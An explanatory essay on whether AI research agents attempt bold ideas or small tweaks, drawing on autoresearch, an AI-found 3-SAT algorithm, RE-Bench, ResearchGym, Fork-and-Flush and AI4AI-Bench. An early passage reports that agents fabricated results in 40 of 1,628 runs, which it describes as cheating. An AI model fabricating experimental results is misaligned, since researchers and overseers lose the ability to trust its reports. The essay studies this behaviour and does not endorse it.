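*Heuresis* tested six search strategies and rated the results for quality, diversity and novelty. One strategy was the usual greedy search. Two others kept an archive of varied solutions. One of these, MAP-Elites, sorts solutions by type and keeps the best of each, so an unusual idea only has to outperform similar ideas to survive. Another strategy evolved several separate populations, and the last two looked for ideas unlike earlier ones.

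Some strategies led to more novel ideas and others to better scores. But no idea was rated "Original", and only a few earned the next rating down, "Minor Similarity" to earlier work. The novel ideas also scored worse than the best known recipes, and only one made the top ten for quality. The strategies could trade quality for novelty but not increase both. *Heuresis* also found 40 fabricated results in 1,628 runs, which shows that rewarding something besides the main score doesn't stop agents from cheating.

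The agents rarely produced original ideas even when the search rewarded novelty, which is fairly good evidence that the greedy metric is not the main obstacle. But "original" may be a very demanding standard, since most human research also resembles earlier work. A novel method may also need more tuning than a familiar one before it scores well, and rewarding novelty doesn't necessarily provide the extra runs.

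Agents look more original when compared with human competitors instead of published research. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) measured how far solutions to machine learning competitions differed from the usual approaches. GPT-5, in a research agent called AIDE, scored nearly twice as high for novelty as human gold medalists, while a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, scored about the same as the humans. GPT-5's unusual solutions were sensible attempts at the task, but their novelty didn't improve performance, whether agents kept refining an unusual approach or abandoned it. So at least some agents can find unusual approaches under a fixed metric, but they have trouble using them to get better scores.

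### A proof pays only when it is complete

AI systems have found very large ideas under a fixed test in mathematics. In October 2026, an internal Claude model at Anthropic found a new algorithm for 3-SAT, one of the central problems in computer science. The problem is to decide whether a logical formula can be true. The formula consists of clauses such as

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)

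and every clause contains three variables or their negations. With *n* variables, there are 2^*n* ways to set them to true or false. Computer scientists had found faster methods than checking them all, but even these took time of the form 2^(*cn*), where *c* is a positive constant. The exponential time hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, held that no algorithm could do fundamentally better.

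Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis. The notation *o*(*n*) means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so for any positive constant *c*, however small, the new algorithm takes fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps once *n* is large enough. The model found the core of the algorithm in 14 million tokens of output with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The proof also exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An OpenAI model independently found a similar result.

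A benchmark that measured speed would have rejected this algorithm. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, the exponent in OpenAI's version grows like

n × log log n / √(log n)

With base-2 logarithms and constant factors ignored, this is still about 0.97*n* for a formula with a million variables. It falls to 0.1*n* only when *n* has about 6,000 digits. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard method in practical 3-SAT software. An agent using a keep-or-revert loop to speed up that software on a set of test formulas would have discarded the algorithm, despite its importance to the field.

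The proof checker is also a fixed test, but it gives no credit for partial progress, so closing half of a gap in a proof counts for nothing. A graded score rewards every small gain, so an agent can do well by collecting tweaks. In the simple model, if a tweak gains nothing, any bold idea with some chance of success is the better choice. With a proof checker, the agent can also spend a long time on steps that have no value by themselves, because those steps can't lower a score. The checker has no noise either, so trying many proofs won't produce one that passes by luck.

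Experimenters could make a machine learning metric work somewhat like this by rewarding only large gains. Suppose a successful tweak gains 0.001, a successful bold idea gains 0.012, and the other numbers are as before. With a graded score, the two are equally good. Now suppose an agent gets credit only if it gains at least 0.010 in a night of 100 runs. An agent that only makes tweaks needs ten successes, which it will get on fewer than one night in 1,000. An agent that tries two bold ideas will reach that threshold on about one night in five.

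The disadvantage is that most attempts get no reward. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI solved 372 major open problems in mathematics, fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. A company may accept that rate for famous problems, but a benchmark on which most agents scored zero could hardly distinguish between them.

Apart from scoring, mathematics differs from machine learning in how ideas are tested. A model can work through a proof by reasoning, but an agent has to run training to find out whether a new loss function works. The 3-SAT result also came from an internal research model, while most of the counts of small changes come from public models, some of them much older. The result shows that a fixed test can leave room for a very large idea, but not that the same model would try equally large ideas if given a training script and a graded score.

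## Which ideas can win in a five-minute training run?

A training score depends on when training stops, and autoresearch stops each run after five minutes. It keeps a change that is ahead at that point, even if the change would lose after an hour, and undoes a change that is behind, even if it would have won later.

In an eight-hour night, an agent can complete 96 five-minute runs but only eight runs of an hour each. A bold idea needs 40 runs in the simple model, which would take 40 hours at the longer length. Longer runs would be a fairer test of bold ideas, but the agent couldn't finish developing one in a night. Lengthening each run without increasing the total time could therefore make agents favour tweaks even more.

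### More steps or better steps

Training proceeds in steps. In each one the model reads a batch of text and the optimizer updates the weights once. An edit can improve the five-minute score by making each step more useful or by fitting in more steps. Suppose an edit reaches the same loss in a fraction *f* fewer steps but makes each step a fraction *c* slower. It saves time only if

(1 − f)(1 + c) < 1

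An optimizer that doubles the time per step has to more than halve the number of steps.

Even a good edit can lose much of its benefit if it slows each training step. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a record set by changing the attention layers. This cut training from 1,440 steps to 1,410, or 2.1%, but saved only 0.685 of about 82 seconds, or 0.8%, which suggests that each step became about 1.3% slower. The textbook version of the technique had missed the target loss with every random seed. The technique worked only after the developers let each part of the attention layers learn how strongly to apply it, so a loop that tested only the textbook version would have rejected the idea.

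The AI company Prime Intellect removed the penalty for slow steps by counting steps instead of minutes. Its agents had to reach a target loss in as few steps as possible, and could change only the optimizer, the schedules, the initial weights and some hyperparameters. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU hours, Claude Opus had lowered the human record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a gain of 2%. Prime Intellect found the agents very good at sweeping hyperparameters and combining methods. Removing the time limit didn't lead to a large gain here, though people had already worked hard on the baseline and the agents weren't allowed to change the architecture or data.

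Model size involves a similar trade-off, because a larger model learns more from each token but gets through fewer tokens in five minutes. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, part of Karpathy's project for training small language models cheaply, puts the best balance at about 10.5 training tokens per parameter. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes roughly *C* = 6*ND* arithmetic operations. With *D* = 10.5*N*, this gives

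N = √(C / 63)

An hour-long run on the same GPU has 12 times the compute of a five-minute run, so its ideal model size is about 3.5 (√12) times as large. If an agent finds the ideal size for five-minute runs, that size will be too small for an hour-long run.

### The same edit on different GPUs

GPU speed affects which settings work best as well as the score. Accounts of autoresearch on three kinds of GPU give some idea of how much. adlrocha's *Auto-research* describes a 10.5-hour session on an H100, and *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* reports that the agent ran 126 experiments in that session. Sundial's *Run Karpathy's auto research continuously to optimize a model* (2026) is a journal of runs on A100s, and The New Guard used an RTX 5090, a gaming card.

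| GPU | Bits per byte, start and best | What helped | Effect of more layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.998 to 0.970 | Halving the batch size, adjusting the position encoding | A ninth layer helped | adlrocha |
| A100 | 1.119 to 1.039 | Higher learning rate, halving the batch size twice | Worse score | Sundial |
| RTX 5090 (first 33 runs) | About 1.14 to 1.100 | Wider layers, higher learning rates | Worse score | The New Guard |

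Extra depth helped on the fastest GPU and hurt on the other two, as we would expect if the slower GPUs couldn't fit in enough training steps. But the RTX 5090 run also started from a smaller model, so the GPU wasn't the only difference. Smaller models weren't always better, since the agent improved the score on the RTX 5090 by doubling the model's width. The extra width may have helped because a GPU can process a wide layer in parallel but has to work through the layers one after another. The New Guard reports that every change that helped made the model learn faster within the five minutes.

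Halving the batch size gave the biggest single gain in the H100 session. A smaller batch gives a noisier estimate of how to update the weights, but the model gets more updates. Early in training, even a noisy update usually helps, so the extra updates outweigh the noise. After the second halving on the A100, Sundial counted 1,357 steps of 131,072 tokens each, or about 178 million tokens. With a batch four times as large, the same tokens would have allowed only about 340 updates.

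Longer runs with larger models can favor the opposite change. nanochat used a batch of half a million tokens, tuned on a 12-layer model, until Karpathy found that a 26-layer model did better with a million. Doubling the batch helped cut the training time from 2.91 hours to 2.76. The change that gained the most in a five-minute run would probably have made this longer run worse. Karpathy then replaced the fixed number with a formula that calculates the batch size from the model's depth.

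### What five minutes can't reveal

Some ideas have little chance in a short run, however good they are:

- a larger model that learns slowly at first and overtakes the smaller one later
- a way to stop the model memorizing repeated data, if the run is too short to repeat any
- a fix for training that becomes unstable after several hours
- a method in which the model learns from its own writing, which is useless until the model writes fairly well

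Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small model scores 0.90 + 0.16/√*t* after *t* minutes and a larger one scores 0.85 + 0.40/√*t*, where lower is better. After five minutes, the small model leads by 0.972 to 1.029. The larger model catches up after 23 minutes, too late for a five-minute run to show it, and after an hour it leads by 0.902 to 0.921.

Testing in stages solves half of this problem. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, quotes Karpathy's plan for frontier labs, in which agents tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". The larger tests would filter out changes that help only in short runs. But the larger model in the example wouldn't reach those tests, because it would fail the first one.

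A tight run budget rules out many bold ideas, but it can still reward a new method that speeds up learning from the start. Muon, an optimizer that the autoresearch script already uses, came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, where it cut training time, and AI companies have since used it to train far larger models. It is an algorithmic change because it replaces the update rule. However, people rather than agents invented it, and a speedrun attempt then took tens of minutes on eight GPUs, which is much more compute than an autoresearch run gets.

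### Twenty tweaks that carried over

Karpathy used a longer run to test whether gains in a small model carry over to a larger one. He ran a private version of autoresearch for about two days on nanochat's 12-layer model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20 that lowered the validation loss. That is 14 to 15 experiments an hour, and one GPU can finish at most 12 five-minute runs in that time, so the private version must have used shorter runs or run some in parallel.

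The reported improvements were all useful tweaks. According to Karpathy, they included better attention settings, different initial weights, and new values for the AdamW constants that control how long past updates influence the optimizer. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) adds that the agent corrected two oversights: a missing scaling factor in the attention calculation and unrestrained growth of the value embeddings, which are extra learned vectors that feed into attention.

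*Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026) explains that the gains were additive, meaning that the changes still helped when Karpathy combined them. He applied them to a 24-layer model and measured how long eight H100s took to train it to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a set of 22 tests. The time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. If 20 changes contributed equally, each saved about 0.6%.

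Luck is an unlikely explanation. When Karpathy ran the previous code seven times, the test score ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three of the runs scored below GPT-2's 0.2565. The new code averaged 0.269 over five runs, higher than any of those seven, although it trained on about 8% fewer tokens. nanochat accepts only changes that should work at other depths, so it selects for improvements of this kind.

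The leaderboard also shows how 20 tweaks compare with other ways to save time.

| Date (2026) | Main change | Hours to match GPT-2 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 29 | First entry | 3.04 | |
| February 2 | Less precise but faster arithmetic | 2.91 | 4% |
| February 5 | Batch size doubled | 2.76 | 5% |
| March 3 | New training dataset | 2.02 | 27% |
| March 9 | About 20 changes found by the agent | 1.80 | 11% |

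The new dataset saved more than twice as much as the agent's 20 changes combined. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success before a user suggested this one. An agent in the public version of autoresearch couldn't have made the switch, because it may not edit the file that contains the data code. In this case, the rule about which files to edit excluded a larger gain than the five-minute limit did, since the dataset's gains were "clear and immediate", according to nanochat.

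### Three settings that reversed

Tweaks don't always carry over to a larger model and a different dataset. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* followed one agent for about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU hours as it designed an image classifier. This was an unusual transformer that applies attention across its computed features instead of across positions in the image. The agent ran about 100 experiments, changed one thing in each, and kept only improvements. It began with models of up to about 6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, which has ten image classes. The researchers then moved the agent to a 22-million-parameter model and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

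Three earlier decisions turned out to be wrong for the second model. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Setting | What it does during training | 5.8 million parameters, CIFAR-10 | 22 million parameters, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Blends pairs of images and their labels | Removing it gained 0.68 | Adding it gained 0.77 |
| Label smoothing | Discourages complete certainty | Removing it gained 0.13 | Adding it gained 0.30 |
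| Drop-path | Skips random parts of the network | Removing it gained 0.46 | Removing it lost 0.60 |

All three settings make training harder so that the model can't simply memorize the images. A small model with 5,000 examples per class hardly needs them, but a larger model with 500 per class does. The agent carried over the old settings without checking them, and retuned them only after the researchers told it to.

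These reversals are weaker evidence about scale than they look, because the dataset and training procedure changed along with the model's size and any of the three could be responsible. Some of the differences are also tiny. A difference of 0.13 points on CIFAR-10 is 13 of the 10,000 standard test images. Karpathy's comparison was cleaner because the larger model did the same task, which may be why his tweaks carried over. The safest conclusion is that an agent should retest its settings whenever the model, data or run length changes, as the case study recommends.

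The case study also suggests that longer runs alone aren't enough to make an agent try larger changes. Its median run took about 2.5 hours, 30 times as long as a run in autoresearch, yet only 2 of the first 42 experiments changed the code rather than the configuration. In the next stage, 16 of 21 did. By then the researchers had given the agent access to published papers, authorized it to edit code and encouraged new mechanisms. The agent and the small CIFAR-10 task stayed the same, but the researchers made those three changes together, so it's unclear which mattered most.

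On that task, one early edit accounted for 21.4 of the 26.9 points the agent gained. It added a feedforward layer, a standard part of transformers that the starter code lacked. All the adjustments to learning rates and other training settings in the first stage together added 2.6 points, about a tenth of the total.

In the last stage, on the much larger ImageNet dataset, 18 experiments raised accuracy by only 0.26 points when each model trained for 100 passes through the data. Training the unchanged baseline for 300 passes raised it by 1.35 points. The researchers did not test whether the 0.26-point gain remained with the longer training.

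### Do small gains explain OpenAI's recent progress?

Progress in training much larger models has recently sped up. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026), reported how well 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict the same private code after pretraining alone. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzed these measurements for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Log-perplexity, the average prediction error per token, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

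These figures don't show how large the individual changes were, because each data point is a whole model. A fall of 0.156 could come from one new method, from 156 tweaks worth 0.001 each, or from more computing power alone.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public information explains most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied ordinary human research that had piled up, and then used much more compute in quick succession. gw offers this as the default explanation rather than a proven one. Even if it is correct, two years of accumulated research could consist of a few new methods or hundreds of tweaks.

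## Do agents become bolder when they have more total time?

An agent with more total time has time for a project that takes 40 runs and can use what it learns from a failure. In theory, both should make bold ideas more attractive, even if each run stays just as short. But the agent could also spend a second day making the same kinds of edits it made on the first.

### Agents led at two hours, humans at eight

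*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, November 2024) compared AI agents with human experts on seven tasks, such as speeding up GPU code and fine-tuning GPT-2 to answer questions. The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. Humans and agents worked under the same conditions, with a starting solution to improve, a machine with one to six H100 GPUs and a way to check their score.

When the best agents and the experts each had two hours in total for a task, the agents scored four times as high. At eight hours the experts scored slightly higher, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

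No expert worked on a task for 32 hours, however. Wijk and colleagues used *best-of-k* scoring, which counts only the best of *k* separate attempts. The human figure for 32 hours therefore comes from the best of four experts who worked for eight hours each. An agent could divide the same total into, say, 16 attempts of two hours. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best score is

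mean + c × standard deviation

where *c* is about 1.03 for four attempts and 1.77 for 16. Extra attempts help only if they differ from one another. If all 16 use the same idea in much the same way, the standard deviation is small and the best attempt is hardly better than the average one.

The humans' large lead at 32 hours may therefore come more from variety among the experts than from their persistence. The change between two and eight hours is better evidence of persistence, because each expert spent all eight hours on one attempt. Agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, so they could make the easy improvements while a human was still reading the code. The experts then caught up, perhaps because they had learned more about the problem.

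The scores don't show who tried bolder ideas. A short budget didn't rule out an excellent result, since o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found a solution to the GPU code task that beat those of all nine experts who tried it.

These models are now about two years old. According to METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), that model did about as well in eight hours as an expert at the 24th percentile. Models have improved a lot since then. *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark for computational biology, reports that in 2024 agents could complete tasks that take humans minutes, and that they can now complete tasks that take humans more than 16 hours.

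A long task for a human isn't necessarily long for an agent. Anthropic's Fable 5, the top model on the Terminal-Bench-2 software benchmark in July 2026, finished the benchmark's longest tasks in about an hour. Finishing such tasks is a different skill from continuing to improve a result for several days. On PaperBench, where agents had up to 36 hours to replicate machine learning papers, scores mostly levelled off after the first hour, although those were older models.

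According to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), researchers ran each comparison of agents and experts at short and long time budgets only once, on models from 2024 and 2025. Current agents would probably keep their lead well beyond eight hours, but a new comparison is needed to show when humans catch up, if they still do.

### Twelve more hours without improvement

*ResearchGym*, from February 2026, tests the effect of extra time more directly. It took five highly rated conference papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method from the code, leaving the data, the evaluation scripts and the older methods used as baselines. An agent running on GPT-5 then had to devise a better method of its own. It made three attempts at each task, with 12 hours on one GPU and $10 of model use per attempt.

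The agent beat the strongest supplied baseline in 1 of 15 attempts, where the task was to explain which parts of a time series led a model to its prediction. It scored about 31% higher than the baseline on one measure and 8% lower on the other, for an average gain of 11.5%.

The developers then gave the best attempt at each task another 12 hours and another $10, but the results did not improve. Progress usually stopped after about nine hours, and the agent spent the remaining time on retries, debugging and near-repeats of earlier experiments. Only five attempts were extended, and each was the best of three, so luck had probably already helped it, making further gains harder. But four of the five were still below the baseline, so they had plenty of room to improve.

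Agents wasted some of the time. In a separate test with Claude Opus 4.5, a training run crashed and its log stopped growing at 12:57. The agent checked the log at least six times over the next eight hours and noticed that the timestamp was stuck, but decided that the computer was probably slow to write the file. In another test, an agent launched three jobs in parallel, saw that their logs were empty and cancelled all three after 52 minutes.

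The agents also tended to keep patching an approach once they had it running. One task was to teach an image classifier new classes without making it forget the old ones. In more than 20 attempts, the agents gave their methods different names, but every method combined small trainable add-ons to the network with a penalty for changing important weights.

In another task, the human researchers had built a new dataset from thousands of documents to help a model handle the vocabulary of materials science. The agents always wrote quick text-matching rules to protect chemical terms instead. Twelve hours may have been too short to build the dataset, but the agents didn't try anything more ambitious than the rules.

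### When the agent already knows the idea

The developers told the agent the main idea behind each withheld method, without any code or settings, but it still didn't beat the baseline on any main task. This suggests that a lack of good ideas wasn't the only problem. On one task, the human solution trained a generator to produce artificial experience for a reinforcement learning agent. The research agent described the method correctly, but its generator never produced any data, and its final score was 71, compared with about 4,100 for the human method.

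*ResearchGym* concludes that agents struggle more with carrying out ideas than with finding them. The hints may have helped more than this suggests, because the paper compares one attempt with a hint to the best of three attempts without one. On three of the five tasks, the attempt with a hint scored well above the average attempt without one. Still, if an agent is told a proven idea and can't get it to work, then *q*, the probability in the simple model that a bold idea succeeds, is low for that agent. Extra hours could raise *q* if the agent spent them getting the method to work, but these agents mostly didn't.

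GPT-5 is also an old model. A current one would probably implement many of these methods successfully, but it is less obvious that it would choose them without the hint.

### Do agents spend the budget they have?

The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had much more time and used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. Each of two agents got six days and $3,000 of model use to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. Both spent less than half of the money, although they could monitor their spending and the researchers encouraged them to use the rest.

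Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours, or 7% of the available time, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. AI reviewers criticized their drafts in dozens of rounds and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results.

GPT-5.6 Sol, working in a different harness on one of the two questions, showed nearly all of the same problems. This makes it less likely that one model or one harness caused them, although the evidence is only three attempts at two questions. These agents had no fixed score to raise and no loop that undid their failures, so neither can explain why they settled so early. They also knew how much time they had. They seem to have stopped exploring because they judged that they had done enough, like the web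 search agents that hardly used a larger search budget.

### Idea basins

Agents might still get stuck even if they never stop working. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose harness restarted them whenever they stopped, with a message telling them to keep working. The 13 tasks included packing shapes into a rectangle, scheduling jobs on machines, breaking codes and locating the source of groundwater pollution. Only one task, building a very small image classifier, involved training a machine learning model. Each run had a budget of about $60 to $1,000 for model use, and typical runs took 5 to 107 hours, depending on the task.

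Cai and colleagues ran the same agent eight times on each task. On one programming contest problem, the final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0. The runs stopped improving at different levels, and the gaps between them stayed wide even after considerable extra compute.

To find out whether the runs were using different ideas, they made a map of the solutions:

1. A language model rewrote each program as a description of what it does, so that coding style wouldn't affect the comparison.
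2. The model then looked at three descriptions at a time and ranked the pairs by how similar their approaches were.
3. An algorithm placed the solutions on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together.

The maps agreed with 85% of the similarity judgments that were not used to make them, compared with 50% expected by chance. On most of the five tasks Cai and colleagues mapped, each run stayed in one region, which they call an *idea basin*. On the scheduling task, however, the regions overlapped and runs moved freely between them.

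An agent in a poor basin can keep finding small improvements without ever reaching the better solutions that another run found. These improvements also make it hard to detect that the agent is stuck. The researchers first tried intervening only when progress stalled, but 15 of 25 runs used up their budgets before that happened, partly because tiny gains kept resetting the stall timer.

### Four fresh starts from the same files

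Their solution combines two operations. *Forking* makes several copies of the agent's files and lets a separate agent continue from each copy. *Flushing* deletes the conversation so far, including the agent's earlier reasoning, but keeps the files.

A fork-and-flush run begins with four agents, each with about 6% of the total budget. The agent with the best score continues alone until the run has used 33% of the budget. Four new agents then start from that agent's files with empty conversations, again with about 6% each, and the best of them takes over. This repeats at 66%.

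About 72% of the compute therefore goes to the three rounds of competition (3 × 4 × 6%). The line of work that leads to the final solution gets only about 46% of the budget, since most of the competing agents' work is thrown away. A single long run puts all its compute into one line of work.

Cai and colleagues compared the methods at equal compute. For each task, they rescaled the scores as

normalized score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

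| Method | How it uses the compute | Average normalized score, 13 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | One agent gets all of it | 0.47 |
| Best of four | Four separate agents get a quarter each | 0.54 |
| Fork-and-flush | Agents compete in three rounds | 0.78 |

Fork-and-flush beat the single run by 66.0% and the best of four by 44.4%, and it had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks. With the same total compute, the best of four agents also slightly beat the single run, in which one agent worked four times as long.

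The percentages refer to normalized scores, so they don't mean that the solutions were 66% better. On packing spheres into a cube, the average score rose by only 2.4%, from 43.87 to 44.94, while on another contest problem it more than doubled. On the image classifier, the task closest to the research in autoresearch, fork-and-flush scored 0.572, barely more than the 0.560 for the best of four, and both beat the single run's 0.429. There were four fork-and-flush runs and they varied a lot, so that task shows a benefit from several attempts but not from the rest of the method.

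### Is the conversation what keeps agents stuck?

To separate the two operations, Cai and colleagues tested each alone on 11 of the tasks.

| Method | Agents in each later round | Conversation | Average normalized score, 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 1 | Kept | 0.45 |
| Flushing only | 1 | Deleted | 0.55 |
| Forking only | 4 | Kept | 0.57 |
| Fork-and-flush | 4 | Deleted | 0.71 |

The first two rows tell us the most about the cause because they differ only in the conversation. The model, files, metric and total compute are the same. Deleting the conversation raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55, which suggests that an agent's accumulated context helps keep it from improving. An agent that can still read why it chose an approach and what it planned to do next is likely to continue with that approach.

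The harness already sometimes replaced long conversations with summaries, but the agents still stuck to the direction they had chosen. A summary can keep that direction even if it drops most of the details.

The results for individual tasks are less clear. Flushing alone beat the single run on six tasks and did worse on five, and much of the average gain came from a few large improvements. Adding flushing to forking helped more consistently, improving results on nine of the 11 tasks. One likely reason is that the effect of a fresh start varies widely. In one run on the shape-packing task, three of the four fresh agents stayed almost exactly where they were on the map, while the fourth jumped 43 times as far as a typical step and landed in another basin. That run scored 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs.

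If a single restart with a fresh agent has a 25% chance of making such a jump, the chance that at least one of four fresh agents does is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. Selection also protects the run from fresh agents that go somewhere worse.

Flushing may solve other problems besides anchoring to old reasoning. The budget counted both the tokens the model read and those it wrote, so a shorter conversation could use fewer tokens per step and leave room for more steps. Long conversations can also make agents worse at basic work. In *ResearchGym*, agents made more faulty tool calls as their conversations grew. A fresh agent might therefore do better because it uses fewer tokens per step or makes fewer mistakes, without being any more open to new ideas. Replacing the conversation with unrelated text of the same length would help separate these effects.

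Telling agents to try something different didn't seem to help. In each later round, two of the four fresh agents got an instruction to choose a fundamentally different approach, even if the results got worse at first. Agents with this instruction won 46% of the 178 rounds, compared with the 50% expected if it had no effect. The instruction may still have changed what the agents tried, but Cai and colleagues report only which agents won. Each fresh agent also had only 6% of the budget to reach a better score, so an approach that needed longer to develop would have lost.

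The agents never learned how large their budgets were, so a longer budget couldn't encourage them to plan a bolder project. The study can't show whether they would have planned one if they had known.

### Why restarts may not be enough

A fresh conversation helps only if the model sometimes chooses a different idea when it starts again. The agents in *ResearchGym* started more than 20 attempts at the image classification task and came up with the same idea each time. Each attempt began with a fresh conversation, so accumulated conversation can't explain the repetition.

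The starter code might explain the difference. The agents in *ResearchGym* could read the code of existing methods, and its developers suspect that this influenced the agents' choices. The agents in *Fork-and-Flush* started with empty workspaces and spread into several basins. The tasks and models also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

How much restarts help probably also depends on the difficulty of the task. Cai and colleagues gave three small Qwen models logic puzzles of different sizes and asked them to satisfy as many clauses as possible. They measured how far each model got from random guessing to the result of a strong conventional solver. If guessing leaves 100 clauses unsatisfied, the solver leaves 20 and the model leaves 60, the model has covered half of the distance. Results varied most between runs when models covered about half of the distance. Every run succeeded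 on easy puzzles and failed on very hard ones, so choosing the best run helped little. Cai and colleagues expect restarts to remain useful as models improve, because researchers will give stronger models harder problems.

### Longer funding for human scientists

Human researchers also have budgets and deadlines. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding biologists and medical researchers in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) tolerated early failure, rewarded long-term success and gave its scientists a lot of freedom. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had short review cycles, goals set in advance and little forgiveness for failure at renewal. Manso's theory that tolerance for early failure encourages exploration predicts that HHMI scientists will try more new things.

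HHMI chooses outstanding scientists, so they would probably do better than average with any kind of funding. The researchers dealt with this in two ways. They gave more weight to NIH scientists whose earlier careers resembled those of the HHMI group, and they compared changes over time instead of final results:

effect = (HHMI after − HHMI before) − (NIH after − NIH before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group published two high-impact papers per period before the HHMI appointments. If the HHMI scientists then published five and the NIH scientists three, the estimated effect is (5 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 2 papers.

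Azoulay and colleagues found that HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished NIH scientists. The HHMI scientists' topics also changed in ways that suggest they were exploring new lines of research. These findings are better evidence about boldness than the agents' scores because they cover what the scientists worked on as well as how well they did.

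But it's unclear from the study how much of this came from time, because HHMI scientists got longer support, more tolerance for failure and more freedom all at once. HHMI may also have chosen scientists for promise that didn't yet show in their records, which the weighting couldn't correct for.

Myers and Tham (2023) isolated the effect of grant length in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*. In a national survey, they asked academic researchers how hypothetical grants with randomly chosen features would affect their research. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks, and the effect was small. Researchers without a permanent job may gain little from a long grant if they could still lose the job in a year or two. Because the grants were hypothetical, researchers might behave differently with real ones.

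Research agents have no careers to protect, so they won't become cautious for the same reasons as untenured professors. But an agent in a keep-or-revert loop faces a similar constraint, because each change has to succeed at the next review however long the total budget is. Extending the budget without changing that rule gives the agent more reviews to pass. HHMI changed both how long scientists were funded and how their work was reviewed.

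More time gives an agent room for a long project and more chances at a lucky result. In these studies, however, it didn't make agents abandon their first approach, and they often didn't use all the time they had. None of these studies gave the same agent different budgets, told it what they were and counted its bold attempts. Researchers could tell half of their agents that they have four hours and the other half that they have forty, then compare what both groups try in the first four hours. If agents plan for the time available, the second group should try bolder ideas during those hours.

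## Do different agents behave differently in the same set-up?

If the set-up alone determined the size of an agent's changes, every capable agent would make small changes in the same set-up. In August 2026, Chi and colleagues tested many different agents on AI4AI-Bench, which gives an agent four hours to rewrite a repository's training algorithm before a final run of up to 12 hours. One of the ten repositories fine-tunes a model to write code, one trains an image generator to make more attractive pictures, and one makes a language model forget selected information. Two involve no training. One of these averages the weights of 72 image models, and the other removes 70% of a language model's weights.

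The benchmark tested 29 configurations, each a combination of a model, a harness and a level of *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) ran in the Codex harness at six effort levels. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 ran in Claude Code at five levels, and Kimi K3 ran in Claude Code at one. Every configuration attempted every task once, for 290 attempts in total.

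The tasks use very different metrics, so Chi and colleagues convert each result to a common scale. A model that has learned nothing useful gets 0, the shipped algorithm gets 0.1 and the optimum gets 1. Any result better than the shipped algorithm's gets

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (result − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

For perplexity, the formula uses natural logarithms. The supplied method for removing weights leaves a perplexity of 53.4, whose logarithm is 3.98. One agent reduced the perplexity to 16.2, whose logarithm is 2.79. The optimum is a perplexity of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the agent covered 30% of the distance from 3.98 to 0 and scored 0.37.

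The average score was 0.166. Opus 5 did best, with an average of 0.250 over its five effort levels, and GPT-5.6 Luna did worst, with 0.117. The scores look low partly because the optimum is a theoretical limit, and no model can predict real text with a perplexity of 1. Two of the ten tasks account for 40% of all the points, and the average on the other eight was 0.124.

In 124 of the 290 attempts (43%), the agent scored below 0.1 and would probably have done better by returning the code unchanged. Many of these attempts fell only slightly short, but 19 scored zero, mostly because the agent delivered no working code or no usable model.

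### Nearly half changed how the model learns

Chi and colleagues classified the submissions from every model except Kimi K3. Of the 263 submissions whose change they could classify, 141 left the learning method alone and 122 (46%) changed it. Submissions most often changed the loss (87), followed by the supervision (66), and only 21 changed the data.

Agents in the same set-up therefore made quite different choices. Algorithmic changes were more common than the studies of autoresearch and MLGym suggest, though these agents ran on newer models and were explicitly told to improve the training algorithm.

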